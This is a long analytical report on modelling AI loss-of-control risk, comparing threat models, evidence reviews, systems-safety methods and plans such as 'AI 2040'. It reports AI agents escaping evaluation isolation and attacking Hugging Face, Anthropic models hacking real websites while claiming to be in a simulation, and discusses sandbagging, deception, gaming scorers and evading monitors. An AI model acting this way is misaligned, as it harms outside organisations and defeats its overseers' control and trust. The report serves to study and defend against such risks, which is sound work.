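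thezvi agrees that Anthropic would probably catch conscious sandbagging in the end. He is less sure about a model that simply doesn't try very hard at safety research, and he thinks this already happens to some extent, though not enough to be a serious problem by itself. A tired employee and a saboteur can hand in the same mediocre report, and a monitor that looks for bad intentions will have little to find in either. The company could get better evidence by mixing in tasks for which it already knows the best achievable result. A large, consistent shortfall on those tasks would be worrying whatever the reason for it, unless the model could recognise them and made a special effort.

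### Outside evidence for the steps

Anthropic's tests cover its own models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of the wider research, meaning that it surveys the field without trying to find every study. It covers 19 recent studies, chosen partly for their influence on discussions of AI safety, that tested systems available up to mid-2025.

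The review divides loss of control into eight properties that an AI system might have. This report classes them as hazards, because having a property is not itself a step towards harm. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study that did badly enough on any of these criteria counted as "speculative", however striking its result.

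| Property | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, with several independent demonstrations |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree |
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong aim in new situations) | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
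| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself without help) | Speculative | Two studies that disagree |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The most rigorous study counts against it |

No property had strong evidence behind it. But "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean the danger is unlikely. A badly designed experiment can make a real danger look doubtful. They also warn that good evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly, since nobody should let an AI system copy itself across the internet to find out whether it can.

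Findings such as their result for situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, can quickly become outdated. Anthropic had already reported in October 2025 that two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, showed worrying signs of recognising evaluations. For step 2 of the running example, in which tests miss a harmful aim, this observation is more relevant than a rating based on older systems. The rating also depended on how it was scored. Stricter scoring changed it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible".

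Uuk and colleagues assessed each property separately and didn't model how several together might lead to a loss of control. They also left out cases where people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems. An analyst can therefore use the review to judge the evidence for a single step in a threat model, but not for the links between steps.

### Motive, capability and evasion

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine such properties into one measure. They took the idea from theories of human crime, in which harmful conduct needs a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. They divided these three factors into 13 aspects:

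| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction |
| Evasion of monitoring | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

The researchers used 29 tasks to score each model on three factors, then multiplied the scores. If any factor is zero, the total is zero, so a model with no misaligned motive would score zero however capable it was.

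They then checked whether the score predicted how 13 AI models would behave in simulations. The 20 scenarios fell into four groups, including covert scheming and cooperation between AI systems to get round restrictions. Each scenario combined one aspect of each factor and had 20 versions, for a total of 400 test cases. A model failed a case only if it completed the harmful objective and another AI system, reading the record afterwards, didn't notice.

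Across the 13 models, the correlation between overall scores and average failure rates was 0.84. It fell to 0.57 when Huang and colleagues compared individual models on individual scenarios. Squaring these figures suggests that the score accounts for roughly 71% of the variation between models, but only 32% in the more detailed comparison. The score is therefore better for ranking models than for predicting which pathway a model would follow.

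GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar capability scores, which the researchers put down to a difference in how well the two evaded monitoring. Switching on extended reasoning made the Qwen models more capable but also raised their scores for misaligned motives. Training a model against its particular weak points, or adding monitoring aimed at them, reduced failures. This supports acting on one part of a pathway, at least in a simulation.

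A high correlation with simulated failures doesn't show that the score predicts real ones. Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the same 13 aspects that make up the score, so some correlation was likely. Real incidents may involve motives or circumstances that neither the scenarios nor the score includes. The evasion score measures the model's skill, not the company's monitoring, so even an agent that is bad at hiding can avoid detection if the company isn't watching.

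### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief investigation the same month.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

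The sequence can be set against the steps that an analyst might have drawn beforehand:

| Step | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| Agents work towards something their developer hasn't authorised | Yes, though METR linked the aim to the evaluation itself |
| Isolation between agents fails | Yes |
| Agents cooperate in an attack | Yes, more than half of them |
| The attack reaches a real organisation | Yes, from 11 to 13 July |
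| The developer recognises the attack while it is happening | No, OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July |
| Copies of the model run where the developer can't switch them off | A break-in doesn't require this, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them |
| Catastrophic harm follows | No |

OpenAI's containment came a week after the attack ended, so it can't have stopped the break-in. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's action may have prevented further attacks, but the agents' goals are probably much of the reason the damage was limited. Agents trying only to learn how a scorer works have less reason to spread widely or attack people than agents seeking power, so a company relying on its safeguards was lucky that these agents had the narrower goal.

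None of Anthropic's eight pathways describes agents that attack an outside company because they are trying to do well in a test, although self-exfiltration could in principle begin during an evaluation. In the pilot, Anthropic concentrated on models working inside Anthropic or a major government, where they were likely to have the most power, and it used evaluations as evidence about the danger.

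The running example has the same fault. Its event tree treats testing as the first safeguard, but in July the trouble started in a test. The real agents also didn't need a manager to give them broad access, so a company that had put all its effort into step 3 would have been guarding the wrong step. The diagram needs another route, in which an evaluation gives agents a hacking task, their isolation fails, and they attack somebody outside. The evaluation team would be the main actor at the start of this route, but its only job in the original diagram is to find the harmful aim.

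The comparison is fair to Anthropic, because its own models did something similar. thezvi reports that they had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three of them. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI led it to review its old records. That is about one attack in 47,000 runs. If all the runs carried the same risk, a check of 1,000 would have had only about a 2% chance of including an attack.

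In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. But Anthropic found clear evidence in the model's environment that it was on the real internet, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When the company edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic called the actions misaligned, but emphasised that the models had never stopped trying to solve the exercises.

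These cases also bear on Anthropic's argument that it would catch reversible harm from its models' work inside the company. The argument is that a misaligned model would try many times, many of the attempts would happen where they could be monitored, staff would notice at least one, and they would then stop the rest. If each of ten attempts has an independent 30% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is about 97%. But if all ten happen where nobody is monitoring, the chance is zero. The incidents show that several attacks can go unnoticed in a place the company believed to be closed off, but they don't refute the argument, because they happened during evaluations and the argument was about internal use.

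thezvi draws a broader lesson from the Hugging Face attack. The misalignment threat model concentrates on AI systems that do harm on purpose, and he finds many of the eight pathways almost cartoonish in the villainy they require. At OpenAI, he thinks, most of the damage was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, including damage to the company's training process. Sabotage of research and poisoning of training data are both on Anthropic's list, but as things a model does deliberately. A diagram that asks only what a hostile AI would do can miss the same damage when it is a side effect.

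Huang and colleagues' framework does a little better here, because it counts curiosity, or exploration beyond the authorised scope, as a misaligned motive, which is close to METR's account of the agents' behaviour. An assessor using the framework would at least have had a place to record that motive, though that doesn't mean it would have predicted the attack.

The *Reactor Safety Study* had already identified failures that were involved in the Three Mile Island accident, but the leading public list of pathways had barely covered where the Hugging Face attack began. In response, thezvi wants companies to assume that an agent can escape from a test environment, rather than treat an escape as somebody's specific mistake. Anthropic says it mostly does assume this. Under this assumption, the invented company would need to give its evaluation team a way to detect and shut down an attack on outsiders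 before running the next hacking test.

### What the law asks for

Governments have begun to require this kind of work without saying how to do it. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. Under Measure 3.3, which applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, companies that sign the code must model systemic risks. The code also requires them to estimate the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that it requires "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and that experts don't agree on what they are.

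California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also calls on developers of the most advanced AI to assess catastrophic risks. Jackson and colleagues find that it, too, largely leaves the method open. Neither law specifies whether a developer should draw a fault tree or write a list, or how it should look for pathways it has missed.

Giving developers some freedom is sensible while the methods are changing so quickly. A law that fixed a list of pathways in 2025 might have left out evaluations as a starting point. But the same freedom lets two companies assess "loss of control" using different definitions, pathways and meanings of "low", so a regulator can't easily compare their assessments. Anthropic's reports also don't fully address the law on their own. The company says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and covers the specific thresholds of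 laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

### Developers who draw their own pathways

If the law doesn't specify which pathways a risk report must cover, the developer chooses them. It has reasons to leave some out, because a pathway it can't rule out may delay a profitable model or embarrass its managers. A team can omit such a pathway without lying, by deciding that it is outside the scope of the report.

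Anthropic's pilot risk report listed nine pathways. The fifth, in which a model tries to harm its developer by leaking confidential information, is missing from the later lists, although Anthropic had called it the pathway it was least able to rule out. A reasonable explanation is that Anthropic had also called it the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. But someone who read only the February list wouldn't know it had been dropped.

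The definition of the threat also narrowed. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Mythos Preview, excluded "honest mistakes", and so did the August report. The exclusion makes the threat model more coherent, because a careless error and a hidden aim need different safeguards. However, it removed unintended damage from the analysis only months before the Hugging Face attack, when such damage turned out to matter. thezvi also finds it odd that cyberattacks are still not a core threat.

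But a company that wanted only to look good would have published much less than Anthropic did. The August report disclosed several of the company's own failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted eleven months, and reports that Anthropic downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, changed his mind about their value because the company revealed so much that it didn't have to. These disclosures are good evidence that Anthropic is honest about the problems it knows of, but weaker evidence that its list of pathways is complete, because a company can't disclose a pathway it hasn't thought of.

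Outside review is the usual answer to the objection. METR and a separate team within Anthropic reviewed the pilot, and both had access to evidence that wasn't public. According to Bowman and colleagues, both reviewers agreed with its assessment of the overall level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. As a result of the exercise, Anthropic substantially revised its threat models and changed some of its training to make models' reasoning easier to monitor.

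METR has also developed a way to report partial agreement. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February report, reports separately whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. A reviewer can then say that a conclusion is probably right even though the published argument for it is poor. But the review didn't cover the eight sabotage pathways, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep certain evidence out of the report.

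Not every risk report gets an outside review. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). According to thezvi, the trust had not requested one for the August report. That report included a review by Claude, which raised a concern about models learning to do well on the company's tests. The concern may be valid, but an AI system is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer in judging whether that system can deceive its developer.

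Even a thorough outside reviewer may overlook a missing pathway when starting from the company's list, because people who read eight detailed arguments will spend their time looking for mistakes in those eight. It would be better if the reviewers studied the company's systems and drew up their own pathways before seeing the company's version. The two teams could then compare lists, and the company would have to explain publicly why it left out any pathway that only the reviewers found.

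## Catastrophes that do not form a chain

Reviewers who draw up their own list of pathways could still miss a catastrophe that doesn't follow a pathway. In the running example, each step happens once and leads to the next, so the company can avert the disaster by preventing enough of the steps. Some writers on AI doubt that every catastrophe would work like this.

They object that some catastrophes would come from many small harms that reinforce one another. Breaking any single causal link between those harms would not stop the damage from growing, because the other links would sustain it. People who break links one at a time may therefore spend their whole budget and still suffer the catastrophe.

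### Accumulation, disempowerment and polycrisis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent AI seizes the world's resources in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

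Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments of every kind spy on their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this ends civilisation, but then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of information start rioting, and governments are too preoccupied with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

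The cyberattack is a poor place to intervene, even though it is the most visible event in this story and an analyst could put it in the middle of a bow-tie diagram as the trigger. Preventing it would leave the world just as fragile, and a market crash might set off the same collapse a year later.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent.

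Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a trigger or a collapse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument, made by Kulveit and colleagues in 2025, that incentives could cause the economy, culture and the state each to drift away from what people want. Eventually people would have no meaningful ability to direct resources or influence outcomes.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes one of the incentives. If AI does a job better, faster or more cheaply than people, organisations that give it the job will outcompete those that don't. The most powerful organisations may end up leaving most of their decisions to AI systems, which might serve the interests of a small group or pursue something easy to measure, such as GDP, at the expense of people's wellbeing. No AI has to escape or seize power for this to happen. An organisation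 that tried to prevent it by giving up AI would probably lose to its competitors.

Bales's own argument is about a polycrisis, in which several crises make each other worse. It has three premises:

- AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
- The harms will interact, so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would have caused alone.
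- The result will be bad enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

He supports the premise about interaction mainly by arguing that some harms would weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. A series of emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 at its peak left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Rich people who can protect themselves would have less reason to act, and disinformation would make it harder to agree on what the problem was.

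A polycrisis could also make an ordinary chain more dangerous. Bales thinks an AI takeover would be easier in a society that struggles to recognise dangers and coordinate a response. In the running example, suppose a polycrisis raised the chance that containment fails from 25% to 50%. The risk of a million deaths would double to about 0.8%, even though nothing about the company or its agent had changed.

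These arguments show that harms could reinforce one another, but nobody has shown that this would outweigh the reactions that counteract it. Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention. He deliberately concentrates on cases where AI does more harm than good, and he notes that harms can also counteract each other. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other kinds of damage.

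### Where a one-way diagram misleads

Bales mentions a loop that an analyst could draw like this:

```
more disinformation ───→ society functions worse ───→ more unemployment
         ↑                                                    │
         │                                                    ↓
people are easier to mislead ←─────────────────────── more alienation
```

To turn the loop into a chain, the analyst has to decide where it starts and ends. In the loop, alienation is also a cause of the next round of disinformation, but if the chain starts with disinformation and ends with alienation, alienation looks like damage that a government can deal with last. Starting with disinformation is misleading too, because automation could begin the process by putting people out of work before anyone spread a false story.

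A chain also gives the wrong amount of harm. Suppose 100 people believe a false story and that the effects, after one trip round the loop, lead another 80 people to believe one. Those 80 lead to 64 more, and so on. A chain that stops after one pass counts only the first 100, but the total is much larger:

```
total = first round ÷ (1 − share that returns)
      = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8)
      = 500
```

If the share that returns rises from 80% to 90%, the total doubles to 1,000. At 100% or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Real societies don't follow such a simple rule, but the calculation shows why Bales worries most about loops in which each round is nearly as strong as the one before.

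The objection that no arrow is necessary holds only if several loops overlap. In a single loop, every arrow is necessary for the harm to continue. A government that prevented unemployment from causing alienation, perhaps with generous benefits, would stop this loop wherever it had started.

Suppose, for example, that disinformation also makes people distrust reliable news, which makes them easier to mislead even if nobody loses a job. If 60% of the disinformation returns through unemployment and 50% through distrust, the total returned is 110%, and the harm grows without limit. Breaking one arrow in the unemployment loop would limit the total harm to 200, and breaking one in the distrust loop would limit it to 250. But if each loop returned 110% by itself, breaking only one loop would not stop the growth.

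So the objection succeeds if and only if the remaining loops are strong enough to keep the harm growing. Nobody has measured these shares for the loops that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe.

### Safety as a matter of control

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of failures. A controller, which may be a person, a machine or an organisation, acts on a process to keep it within safe limits and relies on feedback to find out what the process is doing. Controllers usually form a hierarchy. For example, an operator controls a machine, a manager oversees the operator, and a regulator oversees the company.

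On this view, an accident can happen even when no part is broken. A manager might follow the rules correctly but act on a report that was accurate last week and is wrong today. Someone looking for a faulty component wouldn't find one, because the problem is the delay before information about the process reaches the manager.

Oliver Sourbut's essay *Engineering a Safer World* (2026) shares its title with Leveson's book and applies her approach to AI. Sourbut worked on models of loss of control at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024. He asks whether each controller can sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act on the decision. A controller can fail at any of these:

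| What the controller must do | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Sense | A company relies on records of an agent's activity, but somebody has falsified them |
| Understand | A regulator receives accurate reports but has too few people to analyse them |
| Decide | The regulator understands the danger but is under the influence of the industry it regulates |
| Act | The public wants to stop an AI system but has lost the economic or political power to do so |

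These distinctions are useful because each problem needs a different remedy. More detailed reports would do little to help the regulator that can't analyse the ones it has. In the running example, "containment fails" could likewise mean that the government's duty desk never received an alarm, didn't understand it, hesitated, or sent an order that a computing company ignored.

Sourbut advises analysts to "think up the chain" of responsibility, from the team that runs a system to company leaders, regulators, courts and public debate. He considers AI unusual because the system at the bottom can affect all the levels above it. Unlike a chemical plant, an AI system could produce propaganda that distorts public debate, help to weaken laws that restrict it, or sabotage research meant to make AI safer.

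Some of this can happen without an AI that has a harmful aim. If a company automates its research, fewer employees will know what it is doing, so fewer people might blow the whistle or stop a rash decision. The remaining managers could then find it easier to automate still more. In the running example, this would weaken the people who control the agent's access without the agent doing anything to them.

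Sourbut therefore thinks of loss of control as a series of breaches and escalations, though it may become irreversible at some point. Slow regulation makes this worse. He quotes Leveson's warning that safety standards can take years to develop or change, and so may lag behind current technology.

The same connections can work in the other direction. Sourbut suggests using AI to help people coordinate, trace harmful activity to the system responsible, and protect themselves from manipulation. For these uses, people need AI systems they can trust for the task. A regulator that used an untrustworthy system to analyse its reports could understand the situation worse than before.

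Sourbut also writes that a disaster never has a single "root cause". That may be true, but a single measure could still have prevented one, just as preventing one event below an AND gate prevents the event above it. Leveson's approach gives analysts more places to look for a remedy, but they still have to work out which remedies would be enough.

### Three methods applied to one coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried this kind of analysis on an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed a generic company from developers' public documents, legislation and research, and assumed it already had reasonable safeguards, including monitoring and human review of the agent's code. They defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain,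 check, reverse or stop the changes AI is making in time to prevent serious harm.

They set aside fault trees, event trees and bow-ties because these methods trace accidents to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also decided against estimating probabilities, because loss of control lacks the records and catalogues available for cyberattacks. Instead, they used three methods, two of which come from Leveson's approach:

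| Method | Question | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Do the published plans give somebody responsibility for each safety task? | The plans name someone who can expand the use of a model, but nobody with matching authority to cut it back |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Which instructions could be unsafe, and why would someone give them? | The order to stop an agent may come too late |
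| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Could ordinary variations in people's work combine to cause harm? | The agent's earlier code may become the standard for judging its later code |

The researchers began the STPA by listing six losses the company would consider unacceptable, such as losing control of its code, and eight hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then drew the control structure, in which a safety team oversaw the engineers and the agent, the engineers gave the agent tasks, and the agent changed the company's code.

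Next, they considered seven actions, including stopping the agent, changing its permissions and writing code. For each one, they asked whether harm could result from not doing it, doing it, doing it at the wrong time, or doing it for too short or too long a time. Finally, they looked for reasons each unsafe action might happen. For example, the safety team might stop an agent too late because a warning sat in a queue, or because the team understood the warning but had to wait for approval.

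A language model generated about 250 of these "loss scenarios", which were then checked independently. They were too detailed for the simple system under study, so a separate copy of the model grouped them into general types. Carlucci and colleagues say there are about 30 types, though their published list has 35. In one type, each controller assumes that another will deal with the problem. In a second, staff become so used to false alarms that they ignore a real one. In a third, stopping an agent that was behaving normally makes people less willing to obey the next order to stop one.

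Grouping the scenarios made the list readable but removed some practical detail. For example, "procedural delay" can cover many different delays that a manager would remove in different ways. The researchers also warn that the language model may have influenced which scenarios they considered, so they treat the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

Each loss scenario is itself a short causal pathway. Analysts using STPA therefore still look for pathways, but in different places, especially in the exchange of instructions and feedback.

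The FRAM analysis contains a loop. The agent writes code, an engineer submits it, the company adopts it, and the agent reads it during its next task. Over several months, the company's tests and its idea of normal code could come to reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests may share it.

The running example would need an arrow from step 3 back to step 2 to represent this, because agents with broad access could help write the tests for later agents. If this loop gradually raised the tests' chance of missing a harmful aim from 50% to 75%, the chance of route one would rise from 3.2% to 4.8%. The company might not notice, because nothing would have visibly failed.

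Carlucci and colleagues also describe several safeguards weakening together. Pressure to work faster could lead staff to grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change might be sensible by itself, but because they share a cause, the company may lose its main safeguard and its backups at the same time.

The researchers did not confirm that any of these patterns occur in a real company. FRAM relies on observing how people work, but the researchers had only documents about how work was supposed to happen. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades the safeguards.

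They concluded that all three methods found problems that tests of the AI model alone would miss, and recommended that developers use both kinds of analysis. They also want regulators to consider requiring regular reports of figures such as the time between an alert and a response, with sensitive details going only to a designated auditor.

The conclusion is reasonable, but tests of a model are an easy standard to beat because they aren't meant to examine a company's management. NASA's manual on fault trees treats the drawbridge attendant as part of the system, and a careful fault tree could include an order that comes too late. Carlucci and colleagues did not build a fault tree for the same agent, so their study can't show how much their methods add to a good fault tree. Two teams could find out fairly easily by analysing the same company separately and comparing their findings.

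### Mapping loops and weakening them

One reply to the objection is that analysts can map loops too and look for places to weaken them. The examples from Bales and from Carlucci and colleagues show that this mapping is possible, at least for small loops. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring accumulated harm through a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, as regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole financial system. But Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to design interventions that keep such loops within safe limits, or which early warnings would show that a dangerous threshold was near.

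When an analyst works with loops, the intervention point is often something other than a step to prevent, such as the feedback channel through which a controller learns what is happening. According to Chin and colleagues, sensing can fail because information is biased, too coarse or out of date. The invented company could address the bias by having its security officer read a random sample of agents' original records instead of relying on summaries written by another AI system.

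Shortening a delay can also be an intervention. Suppose a problem doubles in size every week, so that it is four times its original size after two weeks and 64 times after six. A company that cut its response time from six weeks to two by removing internal approvals would face a problem about 94% smaller when it responded, without having prevented any of the steps that led to it. A chain diagram with one box for the problem and another for the response would not show the difference.

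Finally, it may be a capacity to respond. A team that can investigate 10 incidents a month will keep up if 9 arrive each month, but if 12 do, its backlog will reach 24 within a year. Two more investigations a month would prevent the backlog. Bales similarly worries about a society with too many crises to handle. He tentatively suggests giving priority to protecting society's ability to deal with challenges and to limiting the concentration of power.

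Small improvements in several places can add up quickly in a loop. In the disinformation example, 80% returned and the total was 500. Weakening one of the five arrows by 10% would reduce the total to about 357, and weakening all five by 10% would reduce it to about 190. This supports TsviBT's advice to attend to every point of intervention. But cutting any one arrow completely would reduce the total to 100, so concentrating effort is still better where a complete cut is possible.

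Some interventions strengthen a feedback loop. Kasirzadeh describes one in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments respond with even more surveillance. A one-way diagram might show surveillance as a barrier against unrest and leave out the unrest it causes. For any proposed measure, the analyst needs to ask how people will react to it and how their reactions will affect the next round of the loop.

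An analysis based on loops is less precise than one based on a fault tree. With the fault tree, the directors could list the steps whose prevention would rule out the harm, at least within the diagram. In a set of overlapping loops, most measures only reduce the share that returns, and a small error in estimating that share can change the total a lot. The total doubled when the share rose from 80% to 90%, and nobody can currently estimate such a share well enough to tell those two values apart.

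Carlucci and colleagues admit that different analysts could draw different control structures from the same documents. They also refuse to rank their hazards, because they lack data on how often each occurs and think a ranking would look more precise than it is. Their position is honest but not much help to directors who can afford only one measure. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because no official can restore public trust by a set date in the way that the head of infrastructure can close unused accounts. BlueDot Impact already struggled to combine interventions that affected each other.

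Still, the probabilities in a chain are less precise than they look if they change while people are using it. The directors could keep the fault tree for the escape and the theft, and mark the probabilities that a loop might alter. They could then measure the tests' failure rate every three months, using tests that no agent had helped to write, and restrict agents' access if the rate rose.

Gradual disempowerment would be harder to manage this way, because the loop affects the people who would have to intervene. A government that has handed most of its analysis to AI systems may no longer have enough experienced staff to tell whether those systems are serving the public. To avoid this, it would have to keep and train such staff while the systems still seemed to be working well and the expense looked wasteful.

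## Starting from threats or from a desired outcome

A government that keeps experienced staff in case its AI systems fail has to justify the expense, and it can use a threat model to identify the danger. Some strategists prefer to start from a goal and ask which staff, laws and technology the government will need to reach it.

A theory of victory is a plan that describes a safe end state and a plausible strategy for reaching it. Planners develop one by backcasting, which means starting from the desired future and working back to what people should do now. Most of these plans include milestones, such as inspectors being able to tell what is being trained in any large data centre.

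*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a straightforward case of starting from a desired outcome. It contains a full draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. The drafters don't expect governments to sign it right away, so they also describe stages that would build up to it.

Fault trees work backwards too, but from failure. Threat modellers can block a pathway of five necessary steps by preventing any one of them, whereas a plan that needs five milestones fails if it misses any. If each milestone has an independent 80% chance of being reached, the plan succeeds about a third of the time. But threat modellers also have to block every pathway. With 25 pathways and an independent 98% chance of blocking each one, they would block them all only about 60% of the time.

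### Working back from 2040

A very detailed recent example is *AI 2040* (July 2026) by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It is a recommendation, called Plan A, rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write *AI 2040*, explains the reasoning behind each stage.

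In the end state, people have AI systems that they have very good reason to trust. These systems have the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments still decide policy. A president could change the tax system but couldn't start a nuclear war for no reason. Working back from there gives four stages:

| When | What happens | What must already be in place |
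|---|---|---|
| Around 2040 | Governments hand over the dangerous powers, and superintelligence follows | Near certainty that the AI systems are aligned |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use it to study alignment | Data centres that such an AI can't escape from |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better AI under a ceiling that both countries raise together | A way for each country to see what the other is training |
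| Late 2020s | The two countries agree to control AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect | Political will, and technology for checking how chips are used |

The plan has to work even if each country expects the other to cheat. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so the two governments can control the supply of new ones. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for very large data centres. The AI Futures team estimates that this would find 98.5% of these chips. China has a reason to agree because it is behind, and an enforced tie would suit it better than losing.

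During the pause, safety depends mainly on control, because nobody can yet be sure that the AI systems are aligned. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that sending out a model would take decades, and guards search people for storage drives. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to humans.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons for not taking much longer:

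- The agreement could collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, although American and Russian arms control held for decades.
- Either country could train a dangerous AI in secret on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found. The team calculates that reaching a decisive advantage this way would take more than a decade.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can't watch everyone who might do so.

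These are threat models. The plan's timetable comes from them, so it is sensitive to mistakes in them. For example, if inspectors found only 95% of the chips, the secret project would have more than three times as much computing power as the team assumed.

One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement raised a related danger, that researchers might publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another reader replied that the plan already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. The team was open to restricting what researchers may share, given enough political support, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It also said Plan S, an alternative with a stricter halt, might be better than Plan A.

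Other doubts concern the people in the scenario. A reader of the same announcement on AI Futures Project's site thought it assumed that political leaders would treat AI and competition with China as one problem by 2028. The reader also asked why an alarmed American government wouldn't take over the AI companies. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* gives only about 70% confidence that the plan would leave power spread among many actors. If it didn't, the plan could stay on schedule until 2040 and still not produce the intended outcome.

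Plan A is one of several ways to imagine success. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine visions that differ in how much governments get involved and how many organisations develop the most powerful AI. It rates each subjectively for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war and the concentration of power in a small group. This approach starts from outcomes but also considers threats, since a vision scores well only if it deals with all three.

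### Convergence Analysis's case for one goal

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, made the general argument for theories of victory in 2024. It has three premises.

The first premise is that a strategy should reach lasting safety, because a small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it never goes away. In an earlier essay, Convergence Analysis gives the example of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, which comes to about 63% over a century. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 2%.

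The running example covers only ten years, so it doesn't show this problem. Its 0.4% chance per decade of a million deaths would come to about 33% over a thousand years. Convergence Analysis wants the expected time to failure to be at least several hundred years. Even if that time were a thousand years, a constant risk would mean an almost 10% chance of catastrophe in the next century.

This premise is sound for extinction, but it doesn't mean every plan must deliver permanent safety. A ten-year pause could be very valuable if people used it to find something better. Convergence Analysis accepts this in the earlier essay, and suggests that a more achievable plan might give people time to develop a lasting one.

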